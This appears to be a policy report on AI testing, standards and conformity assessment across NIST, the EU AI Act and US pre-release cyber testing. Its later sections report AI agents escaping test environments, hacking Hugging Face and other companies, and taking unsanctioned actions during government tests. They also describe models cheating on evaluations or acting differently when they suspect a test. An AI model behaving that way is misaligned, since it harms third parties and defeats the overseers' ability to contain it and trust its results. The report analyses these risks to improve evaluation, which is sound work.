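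The white paper describes the process but reports no experiment showing that a proxy's failures predicted those of a critical system. Its worked example also shows how easily a match can mislead. The car, the vacuum and the weed killer get identical entries on every dimension except social consequences, where the car scores 9 and the others 0. All three get the maximum score for risk to people, which is surprising for a vacuum cleaner. The template has no entry for speed or weight, although both are vital to avoiding obstacles. If the shared software reacts one second too late, a vacuum moving at 0.3 metres a second travels another 30 centimetres, while a car at 30 miles an hour travels more than 13 metres.

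A failure in the proxy is often more informative than a success. If the vacuum's navigation software freezes when two sensors disagree, and the car uses the same software, engineers have a good reason to check the car. If the vacuum passes, the value of the result depends on the chance that it would have revealed the car's fault. Call this chance d, and suppose the engineers think there is a 10 per cent chance that the car has a certain fault. Assume also that the proxy never fails this test when the car is sound. After a clean result from the proxy, the chance of a fault in the car is

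0.1 × (1 − d) / (1 − 0.1 × d)

This falls to about 1 per cent when d is 0.9, but only to about 9 per cent when d is 0.1, in which case the test makes almost no difference.

Laplante and colleagues recognise that the method depends on measuring how similar the proxy is to the critical system. They suggest adapting statistics from transfer learning, in which a model trained on one kind of data is used for another. They also say that confidence in the proxy depends on whether its training data are equivalent to those of the critical system, which may be impossible to achieve. For example, a vacuum trained on data from living rooms provides very little evidence of how a car's network will classify a cyclist.

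The similarity tests in the third phase help, but they cover only situations that are safe enough to run on both systems. Engineers must infer from them whether the systems also behave alike in dangerous situations. Developers of novelty detectors face the same problem. The inference is most reasonable when the fault lies in a component that both systems share unchanged, such as a program that switches to a backup sensor. It is weakest for perception, where behaviour depends mostly on the data and surroundings.

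### How anyone would know that a standard worked

Counting the organisations that adopt a standard does not show whether it makes anything safer. Schlenoff, who heads NIST's AI measurement and standards division, lists a report called *Towards an Approach for Evaluating the Impact of AI Standards* among the division's work. The main difficulty in any such evaluation is working out what would have happened without the standard.

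Companies that adopt a voluntary standard are likely to be more careful than others to begin with, so comparing the two groups only after adoption can exaggerate the standard's effect. Evaluators can instead compare how much each group changed, a method economists call difference in differences. Imagine that hospitals using a new test standard went from 20 serious software errors per 1,000 alerts before the standard existed to 12 afterward, while other hospitals went from 30 to 24. Errors fell by 8 in the first group and by 6 in the second. If both groups would otherwise have improved by the same amount, the standard prevented only 2 errors per 1,000 alerts, even though the first group ended with half as many errors as the second. Evaluators can partly check the assumption of equal improvement by looking at earlier years.

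For rare accidents, even a good comparison needs an enormous amount of data. Suppose a standard cuts the death rate of driverless cars by a fifth, from one death per 100 million miles to 0.8. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that change at the usual significance level, researchers would need about 35 billion miles of driving with the standard and as many without it. Some 350 people would die in the group without the standard, and both the cars and the standard would have changed by the time the driving was done.

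Evaluators could get an earlier answer by checking the tests themselves in two ways. Neither measures lives saved, but a standard that fails both checks is unlikely to save any. First, evaluators could give several laboratories the same AI system, with 20 known faults, and randomly choose which ones use the standard. If the standard works, those laboratories should find more of the faults and agree with one another more often. Second, evaluators could check whether results from before a product's release predict its performance afterwards, as researchers eventually did for Epic's sepsis model.

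NIST created the zero-draft process to make standards faster and bring in more people, so the process needs to be tested on both. Dunietz, in *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, presents both as open questions for the pilot. NIST can assess participation by recording who commented and which suggestions reached the final text. Speed is harder to judge, since nobody knows how long a committee would have taken without a zero draft. But by the end of July 2026, the project had been running for 16 months and the TEVV proposal had not reached the committee that would begin the formal process.

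## The EU AI Act: standards, conformity checks and public test sites

NIST can only propose standards, but the European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, legally requires companies to test "high-risk" AI systems. The Act leaves most of the technical detail to standards that private bodies were supposed to finish before the requirement took effect. They did not finish in time, and in July 2026 the EU postponed the deadlines.

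### What a high-risk system must show

The Act classes some AI systems as high-risk because of their use, such as in recruitment or credit scoring, and others because they affect product safety. The second group consists of AI systems that are products covered by certain EU laws, or safety components of such products, where those laws require an outside body to assess the product.

The Act applies directly to some of these products, including lifts, toys and medical devices. For others, including cars and aircraft, equivalent requirements have to be set in each industry's own rules. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery from the first group to the second.

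It also changed the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. For example, software that only finds a forklift's quickest route between shelves does not qualify unless a fault in it could make the forklift hit someone.

In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) imagine a clearer case, in which a forklift's AI detects an imminent collision and applies the emergency brake. The table shows what the Act's main testing requirements would mean for this forklift.

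| Requirement | What the maker must do | Example for the forklift |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Find and reduce foreseeable risks, and test against measures and thresholds set in advance | Decide before testing how many missed people would be too many |
| Data | Use data that are relevant and representative of the intended setting | Include people who are crouching or half hidden by pallets |
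| Accuracy and robustness | Reach an appropriate level, state the accuracy in the instructions, and cope with errors and faults | Measure detection with dust on the lens |
| Human oversight | Let people understand the system's limits and intervene | Warn the driver when something blocks the camera |
| Post-market monitoring | Collect performance data in service and report serious incidents | Review emergency stops and collisions |

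The Act sets no numerical thresholds, so a maker that sets its threshold before testing can still choose a lax one. By the 3/p rule, showing a miss rate below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 staged encounters without a miss, while showing a rate below one in 100 takes only about 300.

### A forklift on its way to market

From 20 January 2027, according to the machinery-safety company IBF Solutions, a forklift maker will have to follow the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023). The maker must first classify the detector, because the regulation requires an outside assessment for safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches".

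A detector that keeps learning in the warehouse clearly fits that description. It is less clear whether a network that stops learning before sale does, because the regulation does not define "self-evolving". If such a network does not fit, the maker may be able to do its own assessment of the detector by following harmonised standards, which are European standards written at the Commission's request to support a law. Whether a network keeps learning would be a poor basis for deciding who assesses it, because a frozen network can have the same blind spots as one that keeps learning.

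The second task is to find out which requirements apply. The European Commission must use a delegated act, a type of secondary law, to add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's rules on the matters in the table and on quality management, logs and incident reports. Until machinery has its own AI standards, makers can use the ones written for the AI Act.

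The maker then tests the detector and compiles the technical documentation. If the law requires an outside assessment, the maker hires a notified body, an assessor (often a private company) that a national government has designated. The notified body may examine the design and a sample product, or audit the quality system that covers design, production and testing.

Once the forklift has passed, the manufacturer signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE marking, which lets the product be sold throughout the EU. The marking is the manufacturer's own statement that the product meets the applicable EU laws. It does not mean that a government or a notified body has tested the product.

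After the sale, the maker has to monitor the detector and deal with updates. For systems that continue to learn, the AI Act requires no new assessment for changes that the maker described in the original one, much like the FDA's change plans. But the delegated act for machinery does not have to reflect this provision, so forklift makers cannot yet count on it.

Ståhl and Romani, who represent the European Trade Union Confederation, say that moving machinery out of the Act's direct scope has left workers' protection uncertain. In their example, a forklift fails to recognise a colleague who steps out from behind some boxes, and no record shows whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. The Machinery Regulation requires certain self-evolving systems to record data on safety decisions and keep the data for a year, but it makes those records available to the authorities, not to drivers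 or their safety representatives.

The move need not delay protection, because the Act's rules for products would not have applied before August 2028 under the new timetable. The bigger risk is that the delegated act will be late or weak. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, by EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with workplace risks, similarly concludes that the effect depends on what the Commission writes.

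### Who can check the AI

The procedure differs slightly for products that remain directly under the Act. For example, a lift may use an AI camera to stop its doors closing on a passenger. If the lift needs an outside assessment, the notified body that assesses it also assesses the AI, so the maker does not need a separate AI certificate from another body.

That body needs to understand both lifts and machine learning, and experience with lifts would not automatically qualify it to assess a neural network. The European Union has therefore introduced codes that show what each notified body is competent to assess. One set covers the type of product and another the type of AI, such as systems that process images, text or sound.

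During a transitional period, existing notified bodies can assess AI in the products they cover if the authorities have already checked their independence and competence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, about six months before the product rules take effect. If many apply close to the deadline, manufacturers may have trouble finding an assessor in time.

Some product laws let manufacturers avoid an outside assessment by a notified body if they follow harmonised standards. The Digital Omnibus keeps this option for products that contain high-risk AI, but only if the manufacturer also follows harmonised standards, or specifications adopted by the Commission, that cover all the Act's technical requirements. If one requirement has neither, the manufacturer has to use a notified body. Late standards could increase demand for notified bodies while those bodies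 are still getting used to the new work.

### The presumption of conformity

Once the Commission has listed a harmonised standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a product built to it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. This is called the presumption of conformity.

Harmonised standards are legally voluntary, but most companies have a strong reason to follow them. If a standard required makers of person detectors to test them in 3,000 staged encounters, including 500 in poor light, a maker that followed it and passed would not have to prove that 3,000 was enough. Another maker could use a simulator instead, but would have to convince the assessor that its method met the law equally well.

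The presumption of conformity covers only the subjects in the standard. According to its *General FAQ*, the European Commission reviews the substance of each AI standard before listing it. The presumption makes compliance easier to prove, but a compliant product can still be unsafe because a standard can pass that review and miss hazards that nobody anticipated.

### Why the standards are late

In May 2023, more than a year before the Act came into force, the Commission asked two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards. Their joint committee, JTC 21, therefore started work while politicians were still negotiating the law. In 2025 the Commission replaced its request with one that matched the final text. The committee also needs national delegations to agree on a subject that NIST considers too unsettled for prescribed tests.

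Each draft standard normally goes through a public enquiry and then a formal vote. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC announced that, as an exceptional measure, they could skip the vote and publish a draft if the enquiry result is positive, leaving comments from the enquiry to be dealt with in the next version (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). This saves time, but a standard could gain legal effect with mistakes that reviewers have already pointed out.

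The first standard written for the Act came out in July 2026 (CEN-CENELEC, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). It has applied as a harmonised standard since 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Several others are still drafts. The dates below for logging and cybersecurity come from iTeh Standards' catalogue entries *prEN 18229-1* and *prEN 18282*. The risk-management date comes from the draft itself, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026).

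| Subject | Planned date for enquiry | Actual date | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management | – | October 2025 or later | July 2026 |
| Risk management | – | May 2026 | – |
| Cybersecurity | August 2025 | May 2026 | Listed for January 2027 |
| Logging | February 2025 | May 2026 | Listed for May 2027 |

The finished standard covers how a company organises its work, including who is responsible for testing and how staff control changes. A forklift maker could follow all of it and still have to show separately that its detector finds people. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists 18 published documents from JTC 21 and 35 in development, but the published ones include technical reports and a standard on the skills of AI ethicists.

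The quality-management standard took about three months to go from adoption to legal effect. If the logging standard appears on time and takes as long, it will have legal effect from around the end of August 2027. That is almost a year before the deadline for products, but only three months before the earlier deadline for uses such as recruitment. The logging draft has already been delayed by 15 months at a single stage, so three months leaves little room for more delays.

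### The new deadlines

The Digital Omnibus gives late standards and delays in setting up national authorities as its main reasons for postponing the high-risk rules.

| High-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products such as lifts and medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| AI in machinery | 2 August 2027, under the AI Act | By 2 August 2028, under the Machinery Regulation |

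Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* explains that the Commission wanted to link the dates to the availability of standards, but lawmakers chose fixed dates. Companies may now have to comply before all the standards exist. But fixed dates have the important advantage that these companies, which employ many of the experts who write the standards, cannot postpone the law by working slowly.

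The amendments also clarify that if a company lawfully sells one unit of a model before the deadline, it can generally keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, provided the design does not change significantly. This spares makers from redesigning every existing product, but it could also discourage safety improvements. For example, a lift maker that replaced an old detector with a much better one might have to put the new design through the full process.

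Under another change, the Commission must specify by August 2027 where existing product laws already provide protection at least equal to the Act's, so that manufacturers need not meet both sets of requirements. This could help makers of medical devices, for example, who already have to manage risks and monitor their products after sale. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) calls the reforms more cosmetic than real and argues that the EU has mainly bought itself time. That criticism is fair for the deadlines, but less so for the change for machinery, which replaces one legal route with another.

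### Should private bodies write the standards?

The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and JTC 21 will largely decide what that means in practice. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in EU politics, complained about this arrangement to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions. The group argued that in a 2016 ruling the EU's Court of Justice had treated harmonised standards as part of EU law, so the public should be able to see who writes them and how.

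The group also said that large companies dominate the work. It found that 55 per cent of 143 committee members represented companies or consultancies and 9 per cent civil society, according to *Big Tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns*. When it asked for the experts' affiliations and the minutes of one working group, officials said they had neither. Finished standards have also been hard to access because standards bodies hold the copyright and usually charge for copies. In 2024 the court found an overriding public interest in disclosing some harmonised standards (Euronews, 2024).

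The European Commission defended the system in its reply to the Ombudsman. Since 1985, EU legislators have set the essential requirements for products, and standards bodies have supplied the technical details. Seven Commission officials are registered as observers on JTC 21, and in February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all its drafts. The Commission can refuse to list a standard, and national governments and the European Parliament can object to one after it is listed.

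These checks are better at catching legal mistakes than at deciding how much risk is acceptable. Suppose a draft standard allows a forklift's detection system to miss one person in 100. The Commission could reject it, but says it has no power to interfere in a standard's technical content if the standard meets the legal requirements. Rejecting it shortly before a deadline would also leave companies without the guidance they were waiting for. The Commission has some leverage, because the Act allows it to adopt its own specifications when suitable standards are missing.

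Industry engineers should still have a large role, because they know how detectors fail and which tests are practical. They are well placed to decide how to measure a detector's miss rate, but a government answerable to voters should set the maximum allowed. Publishing the experts' affiliations and the minutes would take little effort and make it easier to see whose interests shaped a standard. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudsman asked the Commission to improve transparency (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

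### Can small firms afford it?

The Commission estimates that compliance adds €23,850 to €40,400 to the cost of certain high-risk systems (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*). Most of that is probably a fixed cost, so the cost per unit depends on sales volume. A company that sells 2,000 forklifts would pay about €12 to €20 per forklift. A specialist that sells 20 would pay about €1,200 to €2,000 per forklift, and might have to repeat some of the work whenever it changed the detector substantially.

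Small firms also find it harder to send experts to years of committee meetings, so the standards may suit companies with large compliance departments. In October 2026 the Commission proposed speeding up standard-setting and giving smaller companies more representation, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026).

The case against exempting small firms is that their products can be just as dangerous. A forklift made by a firm with 15 employees can injure a worker as badly as one made by a large firm, and the small firm may be unable to pay for the harm.

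The Digital Omnibus is meant to cut paperwork without relaxing the safety requirements. Small and medium-sized firms, and some slightly larger ones, can submit their technical documentation on a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept. Many small firms can also simplify parts of their quality management. This is better than an exemption, but it does little to reduce the cost of testing, because staging 3,000 encounters costs about the same whether a company plans to sell 20 forklifts or 2,000.

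### The public test sites

The EU has a separate programme that can reduce this cost. Since January 2023, the EU's Digital Europe Programme and national governments have jointly funded four networks of Testing and Experimentation Facilities, which give developers access to laboratories, specialist staff and realistic test sites. The budget is more than €220 million over five years, with €40 million to €60 million for each network.

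| Network | Sector | Examples of what developers can test |
|---|---|---|
| AI-MATTERS | Manufacturing | Factory robots and inspection systems |
| TEF-Health | Health care | Diagnostic software and medical robots |
| agrifoodTEF | Farming and food | Field robots and crop monitoring |
| CitCom.ai | Cities | Traffic, energy and transport systems |

The facilities mainly serve companies whose technology already works in a laboratory but still needs testing in realistic conditions. Prices vary with the service and the customer, and smaller firms can get discounts within the EU's limits on state aid. A forklift maker might hire a mock warehouse, moving dummies and an engineer for a week instead of building its own test hall. It could use the results in its technical documentation, but the facility's report is not a certificate and does not create a presumption of conformity.

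Developers can also use regulatory sandboxes, in which authorities supervise the development and testing of a new system for a limited time. Each EU country must have access to at least one by August 2027. A sandbox mainly provides supervision and legal guidance, whereas a test facility provides equipment and technical expertise. The Digital Omnibus also lets countries allow real-world tests of AI in machinery, vehicles and similar products before sale, under a plan agreed with the authorities.

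The test facilities mainly address the market's failure to provide shared infrastructure, which the first section illustrated with a hypothetical $10 million facility. They do less to help buyers judge safety, because a company that tests its product there can keep a bad result private and advertise a good one. They also cannot make competitors adopt the same test, although a harmonised standard could.

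The subsidy gives the public more for its money when other companies can learn from the tests. If a test costs €20,000 and a small firm pays half, the public contributes €10,000, but the firm gets most of the benefit if it keeps everything secret. Other makers can avoid the same mistakes if the facility can publish the test method and an anonymous account of the failures. Facilities could reserve their largest discounts for firms that agree to this.

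As with standards, counting users would not show whether the programme improves safety. A better evaluation would assign the limited places by lottery. If 100 suitable firms applied for 50 subsidised places, a facility could pick 50 at random and later compare firms with and without places on how many serious faults they found before sale and how long they took to reach the market.

The original five years of funding end in December 2027, seven months before the high-risk rules for products take effect. Unless governments extend the funding or the facilities can cover their costs from fees, small manufacturers could lose the discounts when they need them most.

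## General-purpose models: government testing before release

The developer of a general-purpose model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, sells the same product to novelists, programmers, banks and power companies, and never learns about most of its uses. By contrast, the maker of a system that detects people near forklifts knows what it is for and can measure how often it misses someone. The US government now tests some of the most capable general-purpose models before release, but its new tests cover only whether a model could help someone break into computer systems. A model could pass them and still be too unreliable for a safety-critical job.

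### One model in a control room

Suppose an electricity grid company uses a language model to advise the engineer on shift. When a transformer overloads, the model reads the alarms and instruments and recommends which lines should carry the extra current. A software firm built the system around a model it rents from a developer.

A sound model can still be part of an unsafe system. If the firm's software passes on readings that are ten minutes old, the model may give advice that was right for the grid then, but following it now could overload a second line. The developer may also replace the model version behind a product name, and the same version can perform differently across hosting companies, for example because one stores the model's weights less precisely to save computing power.

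No single party can therefore supply all the evidence.

| Party | What it knows best | Evidence it should supply |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | How it trained the model and which version is running | Test results with their uncertainty, known weaknesses, and notice of each new version |
| System builder | The data feeds, the instructions to the model and the surrounding software | Tests of the whole system on recorded and simulated faults, including late or missing readings, repeated after each model change |
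| Grid company | Its own network, staff and procedures | Simulator trials in which its engineers sometimes receive wrong advice, and records of what happens in service |

Suppose the model gives wrong advice in 2 per cent of faults and bad readings spoil the advice in another 3 per cent. If the engineers catch four out of five mistakes, they act on bad advice in 1 per cent of faults. A perfect model would only reduce this to 0.6 per cent.

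Testing whole systems is less developed than testing models. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported that specialists agree it is needed but have not settled on how to do it. Singapore's institute has since recommended using realistic test environments and assessing how a system reached its answer as well as the outcome. For the grid company, that would mean checking whether the model used the current readings, because advice based on old ones may be right by luck.

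### The June 2026 executive order

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests advanced models, was working with developers before the order. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Fortune (2026) reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

On 2 June President Trump gave the leading role to other agencies. His Executive Order 14409, which appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop classified tests of models' cyber capabilities. They also had to design a voluntary framework with three parts:

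1. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA, the electronic intelligence agency, decides this after consulting other officials.
2. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

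The 30 days therefore end when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. Thirty days is also the maximum, so a developer could take part while offering much less time.

The order does not mention CAISI, and the agencies only have to consult the Commerce Department, through NIST's director. Senator Budd wrote to the White House about reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings (Senator Budd's office, 2026). Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that CAISI was expected to continue testing internally and that some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI already did. CAISI still published a joint assessment with UK AISI in July. In August, Khanna (2026), a member of Congress, complained that CAISI had no permanent director.

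The administration finished the framework around the start of August. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies attended a meeting about it on 4 August, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) reported that only companies in the process would see the details.

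Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act. On 30 October the government replied that it was withholding all 30 records it had found, totalling 60 pages. The records include a seven-page framework dated 31 July, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026).

The tests measure hacking ability, but the White House official who confirmed that they were final gave no immediate details of the metrics or of how the government would report results, according to Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*. Outsiders do not know what score makes a model "covered", how many attempts it gets at each task, or whether the testers switch off its safeguards. These choices can change a result considerably. For example, a model that solves a task in one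 attempt out of five will fail it 80 per cent of the time with one try, but only about 11 per cent of the time with ten.

### Voluntary access or a licence

The order rules out mandatory licensing or permits for new models. But ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which took them off the market. The government then worked with Anthropic to strengthen the models' security before they returned. On 26 June, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it got approval for a broad launch in July.

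The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to licensing because other developers saw what had happened to Anthropic. The think tank often criticizes the administration, but the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached a similar conclusion in June.

Both episodes came before the framework was finished, so they are evidence of what the government can do with its other powers, not of how the framework operates. A developer may still legally decline to take part, but a company that expects to lose its market if officials object will treat their approval as necessary. For the largest developers, the arrangement probably works like a licence. It also lacks some of the protections of an ordinary licence. Unlike an aircraft maker, which can read the rules that the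 FAA applies, a model developer outside the process cannot read the framework.

The Center for American Progress accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model. It wants Congress to create a temporary power to do so, with mandatory disclosure and court review. That would be clearer than relying on export controls, and it would let a developer challenge a mistaken decision while still letting the government act quickly.

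### A joint British and American test

In July 2026 the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, after its launch but before the release of its weights. Moonshot had launched the model on 16 July and planned to release the weights by 27 July. After that, anyone with suitable computers could run a copy, and nobody could reverse the release. The institutes published their results on 23 July.

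*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser. The model has to turn each flaw into a working attack, and gets credit for intermediate steps. The Last Ones is a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 had ten attempts, each with a limit of 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes.

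| Result | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws with which the model could run any code it chose | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete network attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 and 7 for the best two |

Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model in June. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, while GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent and reached only step 11 of the network attack on average.

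The institutes switched off the American models' safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities, so the table does not show what an ordinary user could get from them. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

Small samples leave a lot of uncertainty. If the 41 flaws were a random sample of similar ones, zero successes would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 7 per cent. One success in ten attempts is consistent with anything from under 1 to about 45 per cent. Even the measured rate understates the risk, because an attacker can try again. At 10 per cent per attempt, at least one of 20 independent attempts would succeed about 88 per cent of the time. Real attacks would be harder, however, because the simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

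The institutes called the assessment preliminary. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could run, and they estimated its overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone. They published a single set of results and mentioned no disagreements, so readers cannot tell how closely two independent teams' results would have matched. Running part of the assessment twice, with each institute choosing its own instructions and settings, would have shown how much the result depends on the tester.

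### The international network's best practice

The two institutes belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose other eight members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and Singapore. In July 2026 the network completed its first guidance for outside evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It covers existing tests that a computer can grade, often with another language model as the judge.

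Under this advice, evaluators of a control-room model would first decide what the test is for. A goal such as "identifies the failed component from the alarms" can guide the choice of questions, while "good at engineering" is too vague. Automatic grading can lead evaluators to choose questions that don't serve the test's purpose. For example, a multiple-choice engineering exam is easy to mark but may not predict whether the model notices a missing reading.

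Evaluators then adjust the instructions and settings until the model performs at the level they want to measure, a process called capability elicitation. A poor prompt can make a capable model look weak, but too much adjustment on the same questions can make it look better than it is. The network therefore recommends dividing the questions into three sets. With 200 recorded faults, an evaluator might explore with 5, tune the instructions on 145 and save 50 for the final score.

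This avoids one error but leaves a small final test. If the model got 45 of the 50 questions right, its true success rate on similar faults could be from about 78 to 97 per cent. The network describes its proportions as a rule of thumb, and a safety-critical evaluation should reserve many more questions for the final test. Evaluators should also run each question several times, compare the automatic judge with human graders on a sample, and keep complete logs.

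The logs help evaluators find problems that don't show up in an average score. A model may cheat by finding the answers online or in a file that someone left in the test environment. It may also behave differently because something in the question suggests a test. Evaluators can report the cases in which the model writes that it thinks it is being tested, but it may notice a test without writing so. For the grid company, a model that behaves well in a simulator may not do so in a real emergency. Evaluators may also be testing a faulty or less precise copy of the model, which they can check for by comparing a few early results with the developer's published scores.

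The guidance does not cover AI agents, deliberate attempts to defeat safeguards, how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, whether it improves people's work, or how to interpret the results. The grid company would find useful advice on measuring the model's knowledge, but little on testing the complete system with its engineers.

Several questions remain open even within the network's chosen subject, such as whether cheaper versions of a test are good enough and what an evaluator with little money should do first. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises a French answer, which is to decide which results would change a decision, then start with light tests to see whether deeper ones are worthwhile. For example, if the grid company would reject any model that invents instrument readings, it should test for that before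 paying for other tests. The network plans to work on agents next.

### When the test causes the harm

In July 2026 OpenAI reported that one of its agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, which hosts public AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests. According to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic models also took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations during UK AISI's tests. The institute called the actions sustained and changed its test procedures.

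A cyber test can cause harm outside the test environment, whereas a driverless car that fails on a closed track normally does damage only there. The testers give an agent tools, time and an instruction to attack, and they may also have switched off its safeguards. If the agent can reach the internet, a mistake about which machines belong to the exercise can lead to a real attack. The danger also grows with the ability being measured, because a stronger model is more likely to find a gap in the barriers around it.

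The test environment therefore needs its own safety case, whose main claim would be that the agent cannot affect anything outside the test. The evidence could include an inspection of every outside connection, an attempt by a separate team to get through the barriers, and a timed trial of the emergency stop. Someone should also watch the agent during the test and know whom to warn if it gets out. The network's guidance already recommends isolated environments and no internet access unless a test needs it, partly to prevent cheating, and these precautions also protect people outside the test.

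Isolating a test network makes it less like the real world. Testers can recover some realism by adding simulated defenders and imitation websites inside the barrier. If a test needs an outside connection, they should have to show why a simulation would not be enough. Vehicle makers similarly use simulation for scenarios that are too dangerous to stage.

### What companies and governments can see

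Developers and government testers each have information that the other lacks.

| Information | Developer | Government testers |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, earlier versions and internal tests | Has them | See what the developer shares |
| How customers use the model | Sees part of it, mainly for models it hosts | See little |
| Rivals' unreleased models | Does not normally see them | Can compare those that companies submit |
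| Classified information about attackers | Usually has little | May have it |
| Performance in a particular control room | Sees little unless the customer reports it | See little unless they test there |

Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* makes a similar case for combining government expertise with the company's experience of running AI systems on a large scale. But only the system builder and the grid company can fill the gap in the last row.

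Despite its advantages, the government can still misjudge a model. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director controls both the standard and the decision on whether a model meets it, with nobody outside to catch errors. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as the Institute for Defense Analyses, act as assessors. These centres already have secure facilities, and because they take no money from developers, they would avoid one problem with proposals to accredit private evaluators. Using them would take extra time, but mistakes in a classified test are otherwise hard to discover.

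### Secret tests and published tests

There are good reasons to keep the test tasks secret. Published tasks can leak into training data and inflate later scores, and detailed attack exercises could help criminals. Keeping the threshold secret also makes the system harder to game. If developers knew that a model became "covered" at 50 per cent, a developer could give its model fewer attempts and report a score of 48 per cent.

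Secrecy also hides mistakes and favouritism. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that people outside the process will have to trust the White House and the companies. Nolan (2026) reported critics' concern that the government may be quietly deciding who gets a head start, since developers cannot prepare for rules they have not seen. Lori Trahan, a member of Congress who is co-sponsoring a bill on oversight of advanced models, wants a civilian agency to do the testing in public view.

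Semafor suggested, more charitably, that the government does not yet have a mature method to hide. That may be right, but it would be a reason to publish more, because outside specialists could help improve the method.

The two sides are partly arguing about different things, because the tasks can stay secret while the rules and results are public. In ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's AI safety institute argues that evaluators should be as open as possible about an evaluation's purpose and method while withholding dangerous details. The Kimi K3 assessment gave useful results without explaining how to carry out an attack. NIST is launching a sequestered testbed for evaluations.

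The US government could do the same without changing the executive order, which requires secrecy for the cyber benchmarking but not for the whole framework. It has withheld the seven pages partly under an exemption for classified information, and says it cannot separate out any part for release. Some of the text may well be sensitive, but a public version could still set out the timetable, the criteria for trusted partners, the general kinds of test and how to dispute a result. A small developer could then find out how to submit a model without needing an invitation to a private meeting.

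## Independent testers: who pays, who accredits and who is liable

Governments test only a few AI systems themselves. For the rest, any outside check is usually done by a private tester that the developer chooses and pays, and that risks losing its next contract if it reports problems. The best evidence on how to fix this conflict of interest comes from a field experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

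### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

From 1996, Gujarat required many polluting factories to hire a private auditor to measure emissions three times a year and report to the state regulator. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) per audit, less than the cost of taking all the required samples, and some auditors were evidently inventing their readings.

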